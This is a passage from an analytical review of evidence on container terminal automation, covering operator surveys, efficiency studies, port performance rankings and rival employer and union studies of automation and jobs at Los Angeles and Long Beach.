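GAO searched for studies published since 2018 on the effects of port automation and found too few to draw broad conclusions. It relied instead on interviews with 34 organisations: 25 ports or terminal operators, four technology suppliers, two industry associations, two dockworkers' unions and a shipping line.

In the report, "most" means at least 23 of the 34 and "a few" means three to 11. Most said that process automation, such as automated gates, had improved terminals' performance, and most said that automation in general can raise capacity and efficiency. A few said that automated handling equipment may be less productive. They included two operators, one in the US and one abroad, whose equipment was unexpectedly still slower than conventional machines after several years of use.

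According to the list of interviewees, only about ten of the 34 ran automated yard cranes or vehicles, so two is a sizeable minority of those with direct experience. Process automation had many more users, and it is also easier to use successfully because its errors cause less disruption. If a camera at the gate misreads a container number, one truck waits while a clerk checks it, whereas a slow yard crane can hold up the vehicles behind it and eventually the ship.

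GAO also describes a success in detail. One US operator spent ten years converting its conventional terminals into a single site with automated cranes and electric guided vehicles. Its managers said that capacity had doubled, safety had improved greatly, emissions had fallen, and the terminal had become the most productive in the country. They also said that the equipment broke down more often than conventional machines and that total labour costs had risen, partly because the terminal was handling more cargo. These admissions make the account more believable, but the operator rebuilt the site, expanded its capacity and automated it at the same time, so the account doesn't show how much each change contributed to the results.

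Another operator said that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, some of them fatal, and had recorded none in the months since it adopted automated yard cranes. This is more informative than a safety score of 6 or 7 because it compares injury counts before and after automation, but it covers only one terminal over a short period.

### Levinson's visits

Marc Levinson, an economist and historian known for his book on the shipping container, has visited terminals in several countries. He gave an outsider's impression of them in *Automation on the Docks*, written during the US dockworkers' strike of October 2024. At most of them, he writes, automation seems to have raised container moves per worker-hour, but in many cases it has not cut the time needed to unload and reload a ship, which is what shipping lines care about most.

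Both can be true at once, as at the hypothetical terminal with four automated cranes. The labour gain also depends on which workers the operator counts. Levinson mentions the "army of technology professionals" who install and maintain the systems. If the hypothetical terminal needed eight technicians in addition to the 28 people in its automated gangs, its output would drop from 3.6 moves per worker-hour to 2.8. That is still well above the conventional terminal's 2.0, but about half of the improvement would be lost.

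Levinson has no obvious stake in any of the terminals, and he supports automation in general. But he names no terminals and gives no figures, and he saw the terminals whose managers invited him. His observations are useful mainly because they match what the two operators told GAO and what McKinsey's survey found.

### Why the operators' survey is more favourable than McKinsey's

Lloyd's List summed up the earlier survey with the headline *Ports are failing at automation, says McKinsey*. McKinsey's main figures covered only costs and productivity. Knatz and colleagues asked about twelve benefits, and their favourable result depends heavily on benefits such as those for emissions, land and truck times. The surveys are much closer where they overlap. Operators gained less than they had wanted on cost per container, handling larger ships and meeting shipping lines' targets. Respondents to both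 surveys also reported safer and steadier operation.

The questionnaire had no item for the crane rate or the ship rate. The lowest score, 0, meant no benefit, so operators couldn't use the scores to report harm. An operator whose cranes had slowed by 15 percent could give no lower a score than one whose cranes ran at the same speed as before. Five operators gave a 0 for meeting shipping lines' targets, and service may have got worse for some of them.

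The people answering also had more at stake. A managing director who reports that automation failed is often criticising their company's decision, and sometimes their own. The researchers promised to publish only combined results, which should have made it easier to be candid, but nobody outside the project can compare an operator's scores with its terminal's performance. The funding is less of a concern, because Knatz and colleagues received $60,000 from the Volvo Research and Education Foundation, and neither terminal employers nor a dockworkers' union paid for the study. However, Knatz ran the Port of Los Angeles from 2006 to 2014, while TraPac was planning its automated yard there.

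Operators that reported large safety gains also tended to report more consistent performance, with a correlation of 0.80. Safer terminals may run more steadily, or enthusiastic managers may have given both high scores. General enthusiasm can't be the whole explanation, because safety scores had almost no relationship with emissions scores.

Thirty terminals didn't reply, including all six automated terminals in Australia, four of which are fully automated. In Rotterdam, only Rotterdam World Gateway took part. Maasvlakte II is missing from both the researchers' inventory and the list of replies. Its operator said publicly in 2021 that the terminal was still less productive than the company's older conventional one, and blamed this on the site being too small. Operators could have had many reasons for not replying, including slow internal approval, so their silence isn't evidence of failure.

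The missing replies could change the result. On cost per container, about 20 of the 32 operators that answered got at least what they had wanted, by the survey's measure. Across all 62 terminals, the share could range from 32 percent, if none of the other 30 did, to 81 percent, if all of them did. The true figure is probably far from either extreme, but the finding about "most operators" applies only to those that answered. The survey also covered only terminals that were still automated, which excludes cancelled projects such as London Thamesport.

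### Comparing the answers with other records

Self-reports are good evidence of what operators wanted and whether they are satisfied, and are fairly convincing when an operator admits something unwelcome, such as a cost saving that was smaller than expected. But self-reports can't show how large a gain was, or what the same terminal would have achieved with new conventional equipment. In two cases, Knatz and colleagues provide other information that helps test the operators' answers.

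Operators said truck turn time had improved by more than they had hoped for. The researchers compared weekly averages at the port of Long Beach from December 2020 to December 2021 and found that trucks consistently spent less time inside the automated Long Beach Container Terminal than the average for the port's four conventional international terminals. This supports the operators' account, although part of the difference arises because the automated terminal keeps its truck trailers off-site.

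The six US operators gave subsidies an average score of 0.33 as a motive for automating, a total of two points out of a possible 42. Yet the Port of Los Angeles had invested more than $500 million in the TraPac project, which also received $60 million in government grants, and the Port of Long Beach had put more than $1 billion into its automated terminal. The operators may have meant that they would have automated without this money. They may also not have considered it a subsidy, since ports generally pay for the supporting infrastructure and operators buy the machines. Unless the operator's rent covers the port's spending, a payback period based only on the operator's costs will make the whole project look more profitable than it was.

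## Statistical comparisons of automated and conventional terminals

Researchers have also compared automated and conventional ports using figures on cargo, equipment and ship times, which don't depend on managers' memories. Most found no clear productivity advantage for automation. But they usually had figures for whole ports instead of individual terminals, and little information on labour, so they could have missed real gains or blamed automation for problems it didn't cause.

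### How ports get an efficiency score

Researchers usually start by using data envelopment analysis to score how much cargo each port handles with its cranes and land, relative to the best performers in the sample. They then run a regression to see whether more automated ports tend to have higher scores.

Three invented terminals show how the scoring works:

| | Quay cranes | Hectares | TEU per year |
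|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal A | 5 | 50 | 1.0 million |
| Terminal B | 10 | 25 | 1.0 million |
| Terminal C | 15 | 75 | 1.2 million |

A handles the most cargo per crane and B the most per hectare, so both score 1. C has as many cranes and as much land as A and B combined, but it handles 1.2 million TEU while they handle 2 million, so its score is 1.2 ÷ 2.0, or 0.6.

In general, the researcher looks for the largest multiple φ of a terminal's output that some combination of terminals could produce without using more of any input:

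maximise φ, subject to Σ λⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢ₀ for every input i, and Σ λⱼyⱼ ≥ φy₀

Here xᵢⱼ is the amount of input i at terminal j, yⱼ is that terminal's output, and the subscript 0 marks the terminal being scored. Each weight λⱼ can be zero or any positive number. The score is 1/φ. For C, the best weights are 1 for A and 1 for B, which give φ = 1.67.

This version assumes that a terminal with twice the resources should handle twice the cargo. A common alternative drops that assumption by requiring the weights to add up to 1, so the researcher compares C only with weighted averages of terminals. No average of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 million can exceed 1.2 million, so C scores 1 as well. When cargo is the only output, the busiest terminal in the sample always scores 1 under this alternative, however badly it uses its equipment.

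The scores also depend on which inputs the researcher includes. If B automated its yard and halved its workforce while keeping the same cranes, land and cargo, its score would stay the same because labour isn't in the table.

### Twenty Mediterranean ports

Tsagkaris and Moschovou (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals*, applied this method to 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean that each handled at least 800,000 TEU in 2023. The output was yearly container volume, and the inputs were quay length, terminal area, quay cranes and yard cranes. They left out driverless vehicles because the data were too patchy.

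The study rated each port's automation on a scale from 0 to 1, using five criteria: use of advanced automation systems, investment in automated machinery, use of AI, participation in innovation and sustainability projects, and how far the port had automated container handling. Only some of these criteria concern machines that move containers. Mersin in Turkey is in the more automated of the study's two categories because of its digital management system, wireless coverage and surveillance cameras. Barcelona is in the less automated category, although it has a terminal with an automated yard.

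The nine ports in the more automated category have an average efficiency score of 0.71, and the other eleven average 0.76. These scores come from the version that allows for size, in which seven ports score 1. Those seven include the busiest port in the sample, Tanger Med in Morocco, and the least busy, Constanța in Romania. In the simpler version, Tanger Med scores only 0.70 and Constanța 0.61.

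For the second step, Tsagkaris and Moschovou used a Tobit regression, which allows for the fact that scores can't go above 1:

efficiency = β₀ + β₁ × automation + β₂ × TEU per ship call + β₃ × TEU per worker + β₄ × revenue + error

The explanatory variables are on a common scale, so each coefficient gives the change in score associated with an increase of one standard deviation. The coefficient for automation was −0.04, or −0.08 with revenue left out. The one for TEU per ship call was much larger, at +0.19. The results table marks only the constant, β₀, as statistically significant.

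With 20 ports and the reported scatter, the standard error of each coefficient must be about 0.06 or more. A 95 percent range for the automation coefficient would therefore span at least −0.15 to +0.07 with revenue included, and −0.21 to +0.04 without it. The data are consistent with a substantial loss, no effect or a modest gain.

Two of the control variables, TEU per worker and revenue, make the result harder to interpret. Automation is supposed to raise TEU per worker, but the regression in effect compares ports with the same TEU per worker, which removes some of the benefit it was meant to measure. Revenue creates a similar problem because it depends partly on how well the port performs.

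The type of cargo probably matters more. Gioia Tauro in Italy, Port Said in Egypt and Sines in Portugal, the only ports to score 1 in both versions, are mainly transshipment ports and are all in the less automated category. A transshipped container counts twice in a port's volume, once when it comes off a ship and once when it goes onto another, but it takes up only one place in the yard. This raises the score without making any machine faster. Without those three ports and four other big transshipment hubs (Tanger Med, Algeciras, Piraeus and Marsaxlokk), the more automated ports average 0.64 and the less automated ones 0.62. This difference is too small to be meaningful, and the original difference didn't mean much either.

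Tsagkaris and Moschovou suggest that poor training and incomplete integration could explain the negative coefficient, but they had no data on either. They also cite an 11 percent drop in efficiency at automated ports as a similar finding, but that figure is the middle of the range from McKinsey's opinion survey. They warn that their regression shows relationships and not causes.

An earlier study using the same two steps, published in *Maritime Policy & Management* in 2021, was slightly more favourable to automation. In its preliminary results, automation was the second most important factor in explaining a port's efficiency, after the stretch of coast to which the port belongs. That study could not include labour effectively either, so both are poor tests of the main financial argument for automation, that it saves wages.

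### A before-and-after comparison at Tangshan

Comparing changes over time avoids some of these problems, because lasting differences between ports cancel out. *Impact of Digital Transformation on Sustainable Development of Port Performance* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Tangshan, a large port in northern China that mainly handles coal and ore. In September 2021, Tangshan launched an online platform for ship reporting, scheduling, paperwork and payments. This is process automation, so the results are not direct evidence about driverless cranes or vehicles.

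Li and colleagues compared Tangshan with nearby Qinhuangdao, which had no such platform, using monthly data from September 2018 to September 2024. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Tangshan after − Tangshan before) − (Qinhuangdao after − Qinhuangdao before)

If both ports would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the platform. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by treating 2019 and then 2020 as the launch year, and found no significant effect in either case.

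After adjusting for regional GDP and the number of berths, Li and colleagues estimated that the platform added 6.9 million tons of cargo and about 103,000 TEU a month. The average port in their data handled 39.5 million tons and 148,000 TEU a month, so the container effect is very large for a system that mostly replaces paperwork. Without the two adjustments, the estimate for containers was a fall of about 11,000 TEU, which was not statistically significant. They attribute the fall to omitted variables, but an estimate that changes this much with two adjustments isn't reliable. When they used another port, Rizhao, for comparison, the estimate similarly changed from a fall of 26,000 TEU without the adjustments to a rise of 111,000 with them.

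The cargo estimate is more reliable, since it was positive either way. But Tangshan and Qinhuangdao have the same owner and serve much of the same region. If the owner had moved a million tons from Qinhuangdao to Tangshan, the method would have shown a gain of two million, although the region handled no more cargo. When Li and colleagues compared Tangshan with Qingdao instead, the estimate fell to 3.9 million tons. Cargo moving from Qinhuangdao to Tangshan would explain a drop like this, but there are other possible explanations.

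The researchers also found that the gain in cargo grew from 5.4 million tons a month in the first year to 15.4 million in the next two. Staff may have learned to use the platform better, or something else may have helped Tangshan. Because only one port adopted the platform, more monthly data could not rule out other local changes. One of the researchers, Junfeng Wu, founded and chairs the company that built the platform.

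### The Forum's review and the work at CENIT

The most cited review is the Forum's 2021 report. According to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021), the Forum found no general productivity advantage from automation and concluded that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size all matter more. It found mixed results for the productivity of remotely operated quay cranes. It also concluded that whether automation lowers the cost of handling a container depends largely on local wages and on how many workers the machines replace.

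The Forum also found little robust data showing that automation had made terminals safer overall, but the operators who answered Knatz and colleagues' survey ranked safety as the largest benefit. These findings are compatible, because removing people from the path of moving machinery should prevent some injuries, and outsiders can't check how many unless operators publish comparable accident figures.

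In the Forum's view, automation works best at terminals with steady, guaranteed volumes. Terminals that serve a captive inland market often have these, while transshipment volumes fluctuate more because shipping lines can move them to another port. An operator can call in fewer dockworkers during a quiet week, but it still has to pay for its automated cranes. A conventional terminal with a flexible pool of labour may therefore be cheaper, even if an automated one would cost less per container at full capacity.

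CIMNE's *No evidence to show automated container terminals are more productive* (2023) describes similar research by Genís Majoral and Sergi Saurí of CENIT, a transport research centre in Barcelona. They combined published studies, interviews, a comparison of productivity rates and the World Bank's port index, and found no evidence that automated terminals are more productive than manned ones. They accept that automation might reduce operators' costs. They think that ports are too harsh and unpredictable for current technology, and that the same problems have persisted since the first automated terminal opened.

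CENIT also wrote a report on behalf of the International Dockworkers Council and the International Transport Workers' Federation, two union bodies that say they are "fully opposed" to terminal automation. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Independent study by CENIT warns of problems with automation* states as the main conclusion that full automation doesn't improve productivity. In the same article, Saurí, who directs CENIT, says only that experience so far provides no evidence of better productivity, which leaves open the possibility that automation does improve it.

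CENIT also works for governments and companies, and the unions' role doesn't make its finding wrong. But its two pieces of work shouldn't count as separate confirmations, because they come from the same centre. The wider literature also contains much less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. Majoral and Saurí relied partly on earlier studies, and Tsagkaris and Moschovou cite both the Forum and McKinsey in support of their result.

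### What the World Bank's port index can show

The World Bank and S&P Global publish a yearly index that covers more than 400 ports. The newest edition, *The Container Port Performance Index 2025*, came out in June 2026. The index measures the total time that container ships spend in port, including time spent waiting for a berth. This matters to shipping lines, but it is a poor way to compare the machines at automated and conventional ports, because a terminal with fast cranes can still have a long queue of ships outside.

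Rankings of US ports show why automated and conventional terminals are difficult to compare. LaRocco's *Only One U.S. Port Makes Global Top 50* lists twelve US ports, three of which have automated handling equipment: Los Angeles ranks 88th, New York and New Jersey 117th, and Virginia 281st. Philadelphia, Jacksonville, Miami, New Orleans and Port Everglades have none, and all rank above Los Angeles. But they are much smaller, and Los Angeles was among the ports that improved most in a year, as congestion eased. A port's rank can therefore change a lot without any change in equipment.

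In the newest index, ports in upper-middle-income countries also did slightly better on average than those in high-income countries. High wages are one of the main reasons to automate, so simply comparing the ranks of automated and conventional ports would partly compare rich countries with China and other upper-middle-income countries. The difference between them would then look like an effect of automation.

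### The Chinese terminals, and Yangshan against Oakland

The best evidence for automation in the index comes from Yangshan in Shanghai, which ranked first for three consecutive years, according to *East Asia Container Ports Dominate Global Efficiency Rankings as U.S. Lags* (Schuler, 2025). Yangshan has one of the largest fully automated terminals in the world, so full automation is compatible with very quick service. The ranking is more independent than the record crane rates that operators announce at Yangshan and Qingdao. Like the records at Maasvlakte II, those rates describe selected ships or shifts.

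However, the index covers all of Yangshan, and the automated terminal, Phase IV, is only part of the port. PortNews' *Fuzhou tops the 2025 Container Port Performance Index* (2026) lists the top five in the newest edition as Fuzhou, Dalian, Salalah in Oman, Mawan and Chiwan. Yangshan has therefore fallen at least five places after years at the top, but that is a small drop in a list of 400 ports and could easily come from changes in weather or ship schedules.

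People who favour automation sometimes compare Yangshan's rate of about 113 container moves an hour with Oakland's 25. The 113 can only be the combined rate of all the cranes working on a ship, while 25 is a normal rate for a single crane. If Oakland's figure is a crane rate, the comparison is meaningless, because 4.5 cranes working at that speed would also make about 113 moves an hour.

Yangshan's figure is plausible as an hourly rate for a whole ship. Lin-gang Special Area's *Yangshan Deep-Water Port sustains world-leading operational efficiency*, an official Chinese account, describes a ship that handled 4,224 "container units" during a stay of 23 hours. That is 184 containers an hour if each unit is one container, or 92 if the units are TEU and every container was forty feet long. Both rates cover the ship's whole stay, during which it also took on fuel.

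Even if Oakland's figure is also a ship rate, much of the gap could come from differences in the ships. Suppose every crane at two ports makes 25 moves an hour, and each ship spends a total of three hours at the berth before and after cargo work. At the first port, a large ship exchanges 4,000 containers using five cranes. Cargo work takes 32 hours and the whole stay takes 35, so the ship rate is 114 moves an hour. At the second port, a ship exchanges 800 containers using two cranes. Cargo work takes 16 hours and the whole stay takes 19, so the rate is 42 moves an hour. The first port's ship rate is almost three times the second's, although their cranes work at the same speed.

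Transshipment adds to the difference because a hub combines containers for many destinations and so tends to exchange more of them on each call. Transshipment also reduces the number of trucks that need to collect containers from the yard. The Mediterranean study also suggests that call size matters, since TEU per call had by far the strongest positive association with efficiency. This evidence does not prove that Yangshan's automation contributes little. Measuring its contribution would require comparing Phase IV with conventional terminals that handle similar ships, ideally in the same port.

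Outside China, the semi-automated BEST terminal in Barcelona makes more than 220 moves an hour per ship and more than 40 per crane, according to *The past, the present and especially the future of automation*, an article in the port's own magazine, PierNext. That crane rate is well above the best shift at Maasvlakte II, and also above the high 30s that an executive told McKinsey were common at conventional terminals. The port has an interest in promoting the terminal, but its figures suggest that an automated yard can keep up with fast quay cranes when people drive the vehicles between them.

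Yet in Tsagkaris and Moschovou's study, the port of Barcelona scores only 0.60. The two results are compatible because the study's method compares a year's cargo with the amount of quay, land and equipment. A port with fast cranes therefore scores badly if it has spare capacity for much of the year.

### How automated terminals differ from the rest

Operators don't choose which terminals to automate at random, and this causes most of the problems in these comparisons. According to the 2025 count in Port Economics, Management and Policy, automated terminals have on average about three-quarters more land than other terminals. Many were also built on new sites, with deeper berths and larger cranes than older terminals nearby. These advantages would make automation look better than it is.

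Location can have the opposite effect. Suppose automation adds one move an hour to the crane rate everywhere, and conventional cranes make 26 moves an hour in high-wage countries and 34 elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to automation. If eight of ten automated terminals but only two of ten conventional ones are in high-wage countries, the automated terminals average 28.6 moves an hour and the conventional ones 32.4. Automation would then appear to lower the crane rate by almost four moves an hour, even though it raises the rate by one.

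The timing of a study and an operator's reasons for automating can also bias the comparison. Maasvlakte II took more than four years to start improving steadily, so a study that measured it in 2016 would have reached a more negative conclusion than one in 2024. Operators who expect strikes or a shortage of workers have more reason to automate, and those problems may slow the terminal whatever equipment it uses.

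Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they can measure them. In a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Gu found no strong statistical relation between a terminal's level of automation and characteristics such as size, although newer automated terminals were more likely to be fully automated. That is mildly reassuring about size, but not about things that are harder to measure, such as the quality of management or relations with the workforce.

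Comparing whole ports also obscures effects at single terminals. If an automated terminal handles a quarter of a port's containers and its cranes are 20 percent slower or faster than the others, the port's average crane rate changes by only about 5 percent.

### Data that would isolate the effect

A convincing study would follow individual terminals for several years before and after automation, alongside similar terminals that bought new conventional equipment at about the same time. It would need each terminal's crane rate, ship rate and crane hours, as well as the size of the ships, the number of containers per call and the share of transshipment. To test the financial case, it would also need capital costs and all labour hours, including those of technicians and remote operators. It would include cancelled projects so that the sample was not limited to those that went ahead.

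Following the same terminals matters partly because there are so few of them. Suppose crane rates differ between terminals with a standard deviation of five moves an hour, and automation changes the rate by two. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this in a single year's data, using the usual 5 percent significance test, a researcher would need:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 ÷ 2)² = 98 terminals in each group

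That is more automated terminals than exist. Detecting a difference of five moves would take only 16 terminals in each group, so the lack of a clear pattern is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. If the researcher instead measured the change at each terminal, and the standard deviation of those changes was three moves, about 35 terminals in each group would be enough to detect a difference of two moves.

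When a terminal converts in stages, the operator could also compare how quickly the automated and conventional halves of the yard serve trucks and quay vehicles in the same week, with the same ships, weather and management. It would have to assign containers to the two halves in a comparable way, and the result wouldn't capture faults that affect the whole terminal. But the terminal's operating system already logs most of the necessary data. The International Transport Forum has recommended that the costs and benefits of automation projects be better identified, and according to Hansa it wants any evaluations made public.

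## Rival studies of automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach

Two of the 13 container terminals at the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach automated during the 2010s. The others draw on the same dockworkers under the same union contract, so they make a closer comparison than ports in other countries. In May 2022 the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents shipping lines and terminal operators on the US West Coast, released a study it had commissioned. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022) found that automation had created work. A month later, *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022), funded by the dockworkers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, found that automation had eliminated hundreds of jobs. The association and the union were negotiating a new contract at the time. The two studies disagree much less in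 their figures than in their conclusions.

### What the terminals built and who paid

TraPac, in Los Angeles, converted part of a working terminal. The Port of Los Angeles' *TraPac Container Terminal* lists 220 acres and four berths, two of them automated. The first 33 acres of automated yard were fully operational in August 2014, and *Berths 144-147 Automated Backland Redevelopment at POLA* gives March 2017 as the expected completion date for another 72. According to the Los Angeles Harbor Department's draft report *Container Terminal Automation* (2014), the design had 40 automated stacking cranes and driverless shuttle carriers, a kind of low straddle carrier. Terminals of this type need about three shuttle carriers per quay crane, while most terminals in Los Angeles used seven or eight tractors with drivers. The department also expected the site's irregular shape to cause difficulties,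 since it forced TraPac to lay out its stacks in different directions and lengths.

Long Beach Container Terminal was closer to a new build. Fawcett writes in *Automated Container Terminals* that the port combined two older terminals and 55 acres of landfill into a 345-acre site that could handle 3.3 million TEU a year. The first part opened in April 2016. LAist's *Robots steal port jobs — but they also fight climate change* describes 72 driverless vehicles and 48 stacking cranes, which four people could control at once.

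Sources disagree about how much the projects cost and who paid for them. In 2012 the Port of Los Angeles put TraPac's whole expansion at $365 million, according to Maritime Professional's *Port of LA Construction Contracts Approved*. Nacht and Henry later gave figures of $700 million for TraPac and $1.4 billion for Long Beach, and wrote that the terminals had invested the money. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024) says the two port authorities paid most of the $700 million and all of the $1.4 billion, and that the Long Beach operator also spent heavily on equipment.

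An Australian firm's North American arm bought the Long Beach terminal for $1.78 billion in 2019, so at least one investor expected good profits from it. The price alone doesn't show that automation paid off, because the buyer also got a long lease on a large, modern site that the port had already rebuilt. Nacht and Henry expect automation to lower handling costs, but they give no cost per container for either terminal and accept that the investment can take 15 years or more to pay off.

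### The employers' figures

Nacht was a professor of public policy at Berkeley. Henry founded a company that sells automated systems for tracking containers in yards, according to AJOT's *Do automated LA and Long Beach container terminals generate more work*.

Nacht and Henry's most striking claim is that the two automated terminals had processed containers twice as fast as the conventional ones since the pandemic surge in imports. The chart behind it shows labour productivity, measured in TEU per hour of dockworkers' labour, from January 2019 to August 2021. They give no crane rates or ship rates, so their study doesn't show that ships left sooner. The size of the gap is also uncertain. It is "twice as fast" in their summary, "up to twice as fast" in their main text, and "at times more than twice as fast" in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary*.

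The second claim is that the automated terminals handled 44 percent more cargo per acre between January 2020 and February 2022, at 510 TEU against about 350. These must be monthly figures, because at 510 TEU per acre a month, the two sites' 565 acres would handle about 3.5 million TEU a year. That is 17 percent of the 20 million that passed through the two ports in 2021, close to the 18 percent share the UCLA Labor Center reported.

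The land figure is more persuasive than the speed figure because automated cranes can stack containers closer together. But throughput per acre also depends on how much cargo shipping lines send. When a line moves its business from a conventional terminal to an automated one, throughput per acre falls at the first and rises at the second, even if neither terminal changes how it works. The Long Beach terminal also saves space by keeping truck trailers off-site, which a conventional terminal could do too.

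Nacht and Henry's third claim is that paid hours rose faster at the automated terminals, by 31.5 percent from 2015 to 2021, compared with 13.9 percent at the others. These totals exclude mechanics and guards. Automated equipment probably needs more maintenance, so the totals may not count some of the work that automation created.

The baseline is a bigger problem. Nacht and Henry call 2015 the last year before automated operations, but TraPac's first automated section had been running since August 2014, and the rest of the terminal was still under construction. They also don't say whether the 2015 figure for Long Beach covers one or both of the older terminals that the new one replaced. If it covers only one, combining the two sites would have raised the hours even without automation.

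Nacht and Henry also report that the number of containers at the two terminals more than doubled. Combined with the rise in hours, this gives the change in labour per container:

1.315 ÷ 2 = 0.66

Each container at the automated terminals therefore took at least 34 percent less labour than in 2015. Cargo at the two ports together grew by about 30 percent over the same period, and the automated terminals' share rose from 9 percent in 2013 to 18 percent later. If the share was still 9 percent in 2015, then roughly estimated, cargo at the conventional terminals grew about 17 percent and their labour per container fell by only about 3 percent, while labour per container at the automated terminals fell by half.

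### The union's figures

Flaming and Burns work at the Economic Roundtable, a nonprofit research group in Los Angeles. Flaming said the longshore union, which funded their study, had no say in its content, according to Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*.

Two measures of automation's effect are the hours of dockwork per container and how hours worked on land compare with hours worked on the ship. Machines have taken over little of the work on board, such as lashing (securing containers to one another), so hours there should roughly double if a terminal's cargo doubles. If hours on land grow much less, machines have probably replaced people there. Schmidt (2022), in *Why does the U.S. lag other nations so badly*, reports that work at both automated terminals fell compared with the conventional ones, and that the shift away from work on land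 was sharpest at Long Beach.

From these measures, Flaming and Burns estimated that automation had eliminated between 572 and 627 jobs a year in 2020 and 2021, equal to 4.4 to 4.8 percent of the roughly 13,000 dockworkers at the two ports.

The conversion from hours to jobs is doubtful. Transport Topics gives the yearly loss as 535,848 hours, or only 937 hours for each of 572 jobs. The average dockworker there works about 1,500 hours a year. At that rate, the lost hours would equal 357 jobs, or 2.7 percent of the workforce.

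The employers' productivity claim, however, implies a larger loss than the union's researchers found. Of every 100 TEU, 82 go through conventional terminals and 18 through automated ones. If the conventional terminals need one hour of labour per TEU and the automated ones need half an hour, the work takes 82 + 9 = 91 hours instead of 100, a loss of 9 percent. The Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* makes a more modest claim, that modern terminals are about 50 percent more efficient and move more cargo per work hour, but gives no method. If they move 50 percent more per hour, the loss is 6 percent.

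These calculations probably overstate automation's effect, because they attribute the whole difference in labour productivity to it. Still, an employer who says that automated terminals handle twice as much cargo per hour of work can't easily deny that they need fewer workers for a given amount of cargo. On the union's side, Flaming and Burns cite McKinsey's survey as evidence that automated ports are less productive, but their own finding of fewer hours per container means that labour productivity rose. Both claims can be true if McKinsey's respondents were thinking of crane speeds.

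The lost work did not lead to layoffs. Michigan Public's *Before the holiday season, workers at America's busiest ports are fighting* (2022) explains that union members have guaranteed pay and that the pandemic surge had kept them busy. "Casuals", who take the shifts that members leave, had the most to lose. The UCLA Labor Center counts more than 10,000 of them, though not all seek regular work. Casuals get no medical benefits and must build up hours, often for years, before they can join the union, so losing work to automation may lengthen their wait.

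### More work at one terminal, less across the port

Hours worked can rise at an automated terminal even when automation reduces work overall. In a hypothetical port, for example, terminal A automates and doubles its cargo, while terminal B stays conventional.

| | Before | After, port's cargo unchanged | After, port's cargo up 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers at A | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
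| Containers at B | 400,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Hours per container at A | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Hours per container at B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total hours at A | 200,000 | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| Total hours at B | 800,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total hours at the port | 1,000,000 | 860,000 | 1,260,000 |
| Port's hours for the same cargo without automation | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |

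Hours worked at terminal A rise 30 percent in both cases, almost the same as the increase Nacht and Henry found. If the port's cargo stays the same, terminal B loses a quarter of its work. If cargo grows by 40 percent, both terminals need more labour than before and nobody has to lose a job, as happened at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Either way, the port needs 140,000 fewer hours than it would have without automation, equivalent to 70 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours a year.

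The employers' best reply is that the port would have had less cargo without automation. In the last column, total work would be unchanged if 70,000 of A's containers would otherwise have gone to another port. That is 35 percent of A's cargo, the same as the percentage fall in its hours per container. The required share of cargo always equals the percentage fall if hours per container at the other terminals stay the same. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, hours per container fell by between a third and a half, so automation would have had to attract or keep roughly that share of the two terminals' cargo to leave total work unchanged.

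That seems unlikely for normal years. Nacht and Henry cite a forecast, made before the surge, that the ports would not reach full capacity until 2028, so shipping lines could have found room at the conventional terminals. During the surge, though, more than 100 ships were at times waiting offshore, and the extra capacity may well have kept some cargo from going elsewhere, but Nacht and Henry don't estimate how much.

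Flaming and Burns attribute most of the automated terminals' growth to cargo diverted from other terminals and to larger sites. The terminals' shares of cargo support the diversion explanation. If the two terminals had stayed at 9 percent of the ports' cargo, their volume would have grown 30 percent from 2015 to 2021. Instead, their share rose to 18 percent and their volume grew 160 percent, so about four-fifths of the increase came from their larger share. Diversion slowed growth at the conventional terminals, but they still handled more cargo in 2021 than in 2015.

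The next table compares the studies' main claims.

| Claim | Period | Comparison group | Unit | Treatment of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers: twice as fast | 2019–2021, no earlier baseline | Conventional terminals at the two ports | TEU per hour of labour | Doesn't separate automation from new sites and equipment |
| Employers: 44% more cargo per acre | 2020–2022, no earlier baseline | Conventional terminals at the two ports | TEU per acre | Adjusts for the size of the site but not for diverted cargo |
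| Employers: hours up 31.5% | 2015 baseline, compared with 2021 | Conventional terminals, where hours rose 13.9% | Total paid hours, without mechanics and guards | Credits automation with the growth in cargo |
| Union: 572–627 jobs lost | Before automation, compared with 2020 and 2021 | Conventional terminals, and work on board ships | Hours per container; hours on land relative to hours on board | Adjusts for cargo volume but not for other changes to the site |
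| Union: growth came mostly from diverted cargo | 2013 baseline | All terminals at the two ports | Share of containers | Treats the larger share as work taken from other terminals |

The two studies' claims about jobs rest on different comparisons. Nacht and Henry compared hours in 2021 with hours in 2015, while Flaming and Burns compared actual hours with the hours the same cargo would have needed without automation. The second comparison is the right one for deciding whether automation eliminated jobs, although it requires an assumption about where the cargo would have gone. The rise in total hours still helps explain why automation led to no layoffs.

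The employers also point out that the union's registered workforce grew 11.2 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach from 2015 to 2021, but only 8.4 percent at other West Coast ports. This is weak evidence, since most terminals at the two ports were conventional and the ports' cargo was also growing.

### The UCLA study

A 2020 California law required the UCLA Labor Center to study the likely effects of automation at the two ports. The centre convened a panel of three union representatives, three terminal operators, two port executives and two people appointed by the legislature. The panel met six times between April 2022 and October 2023, and the researchers interviewed each member for 60 to 90 minutes. The centre also designed a survey of dockworkers but dropped it because contract talks were under way.

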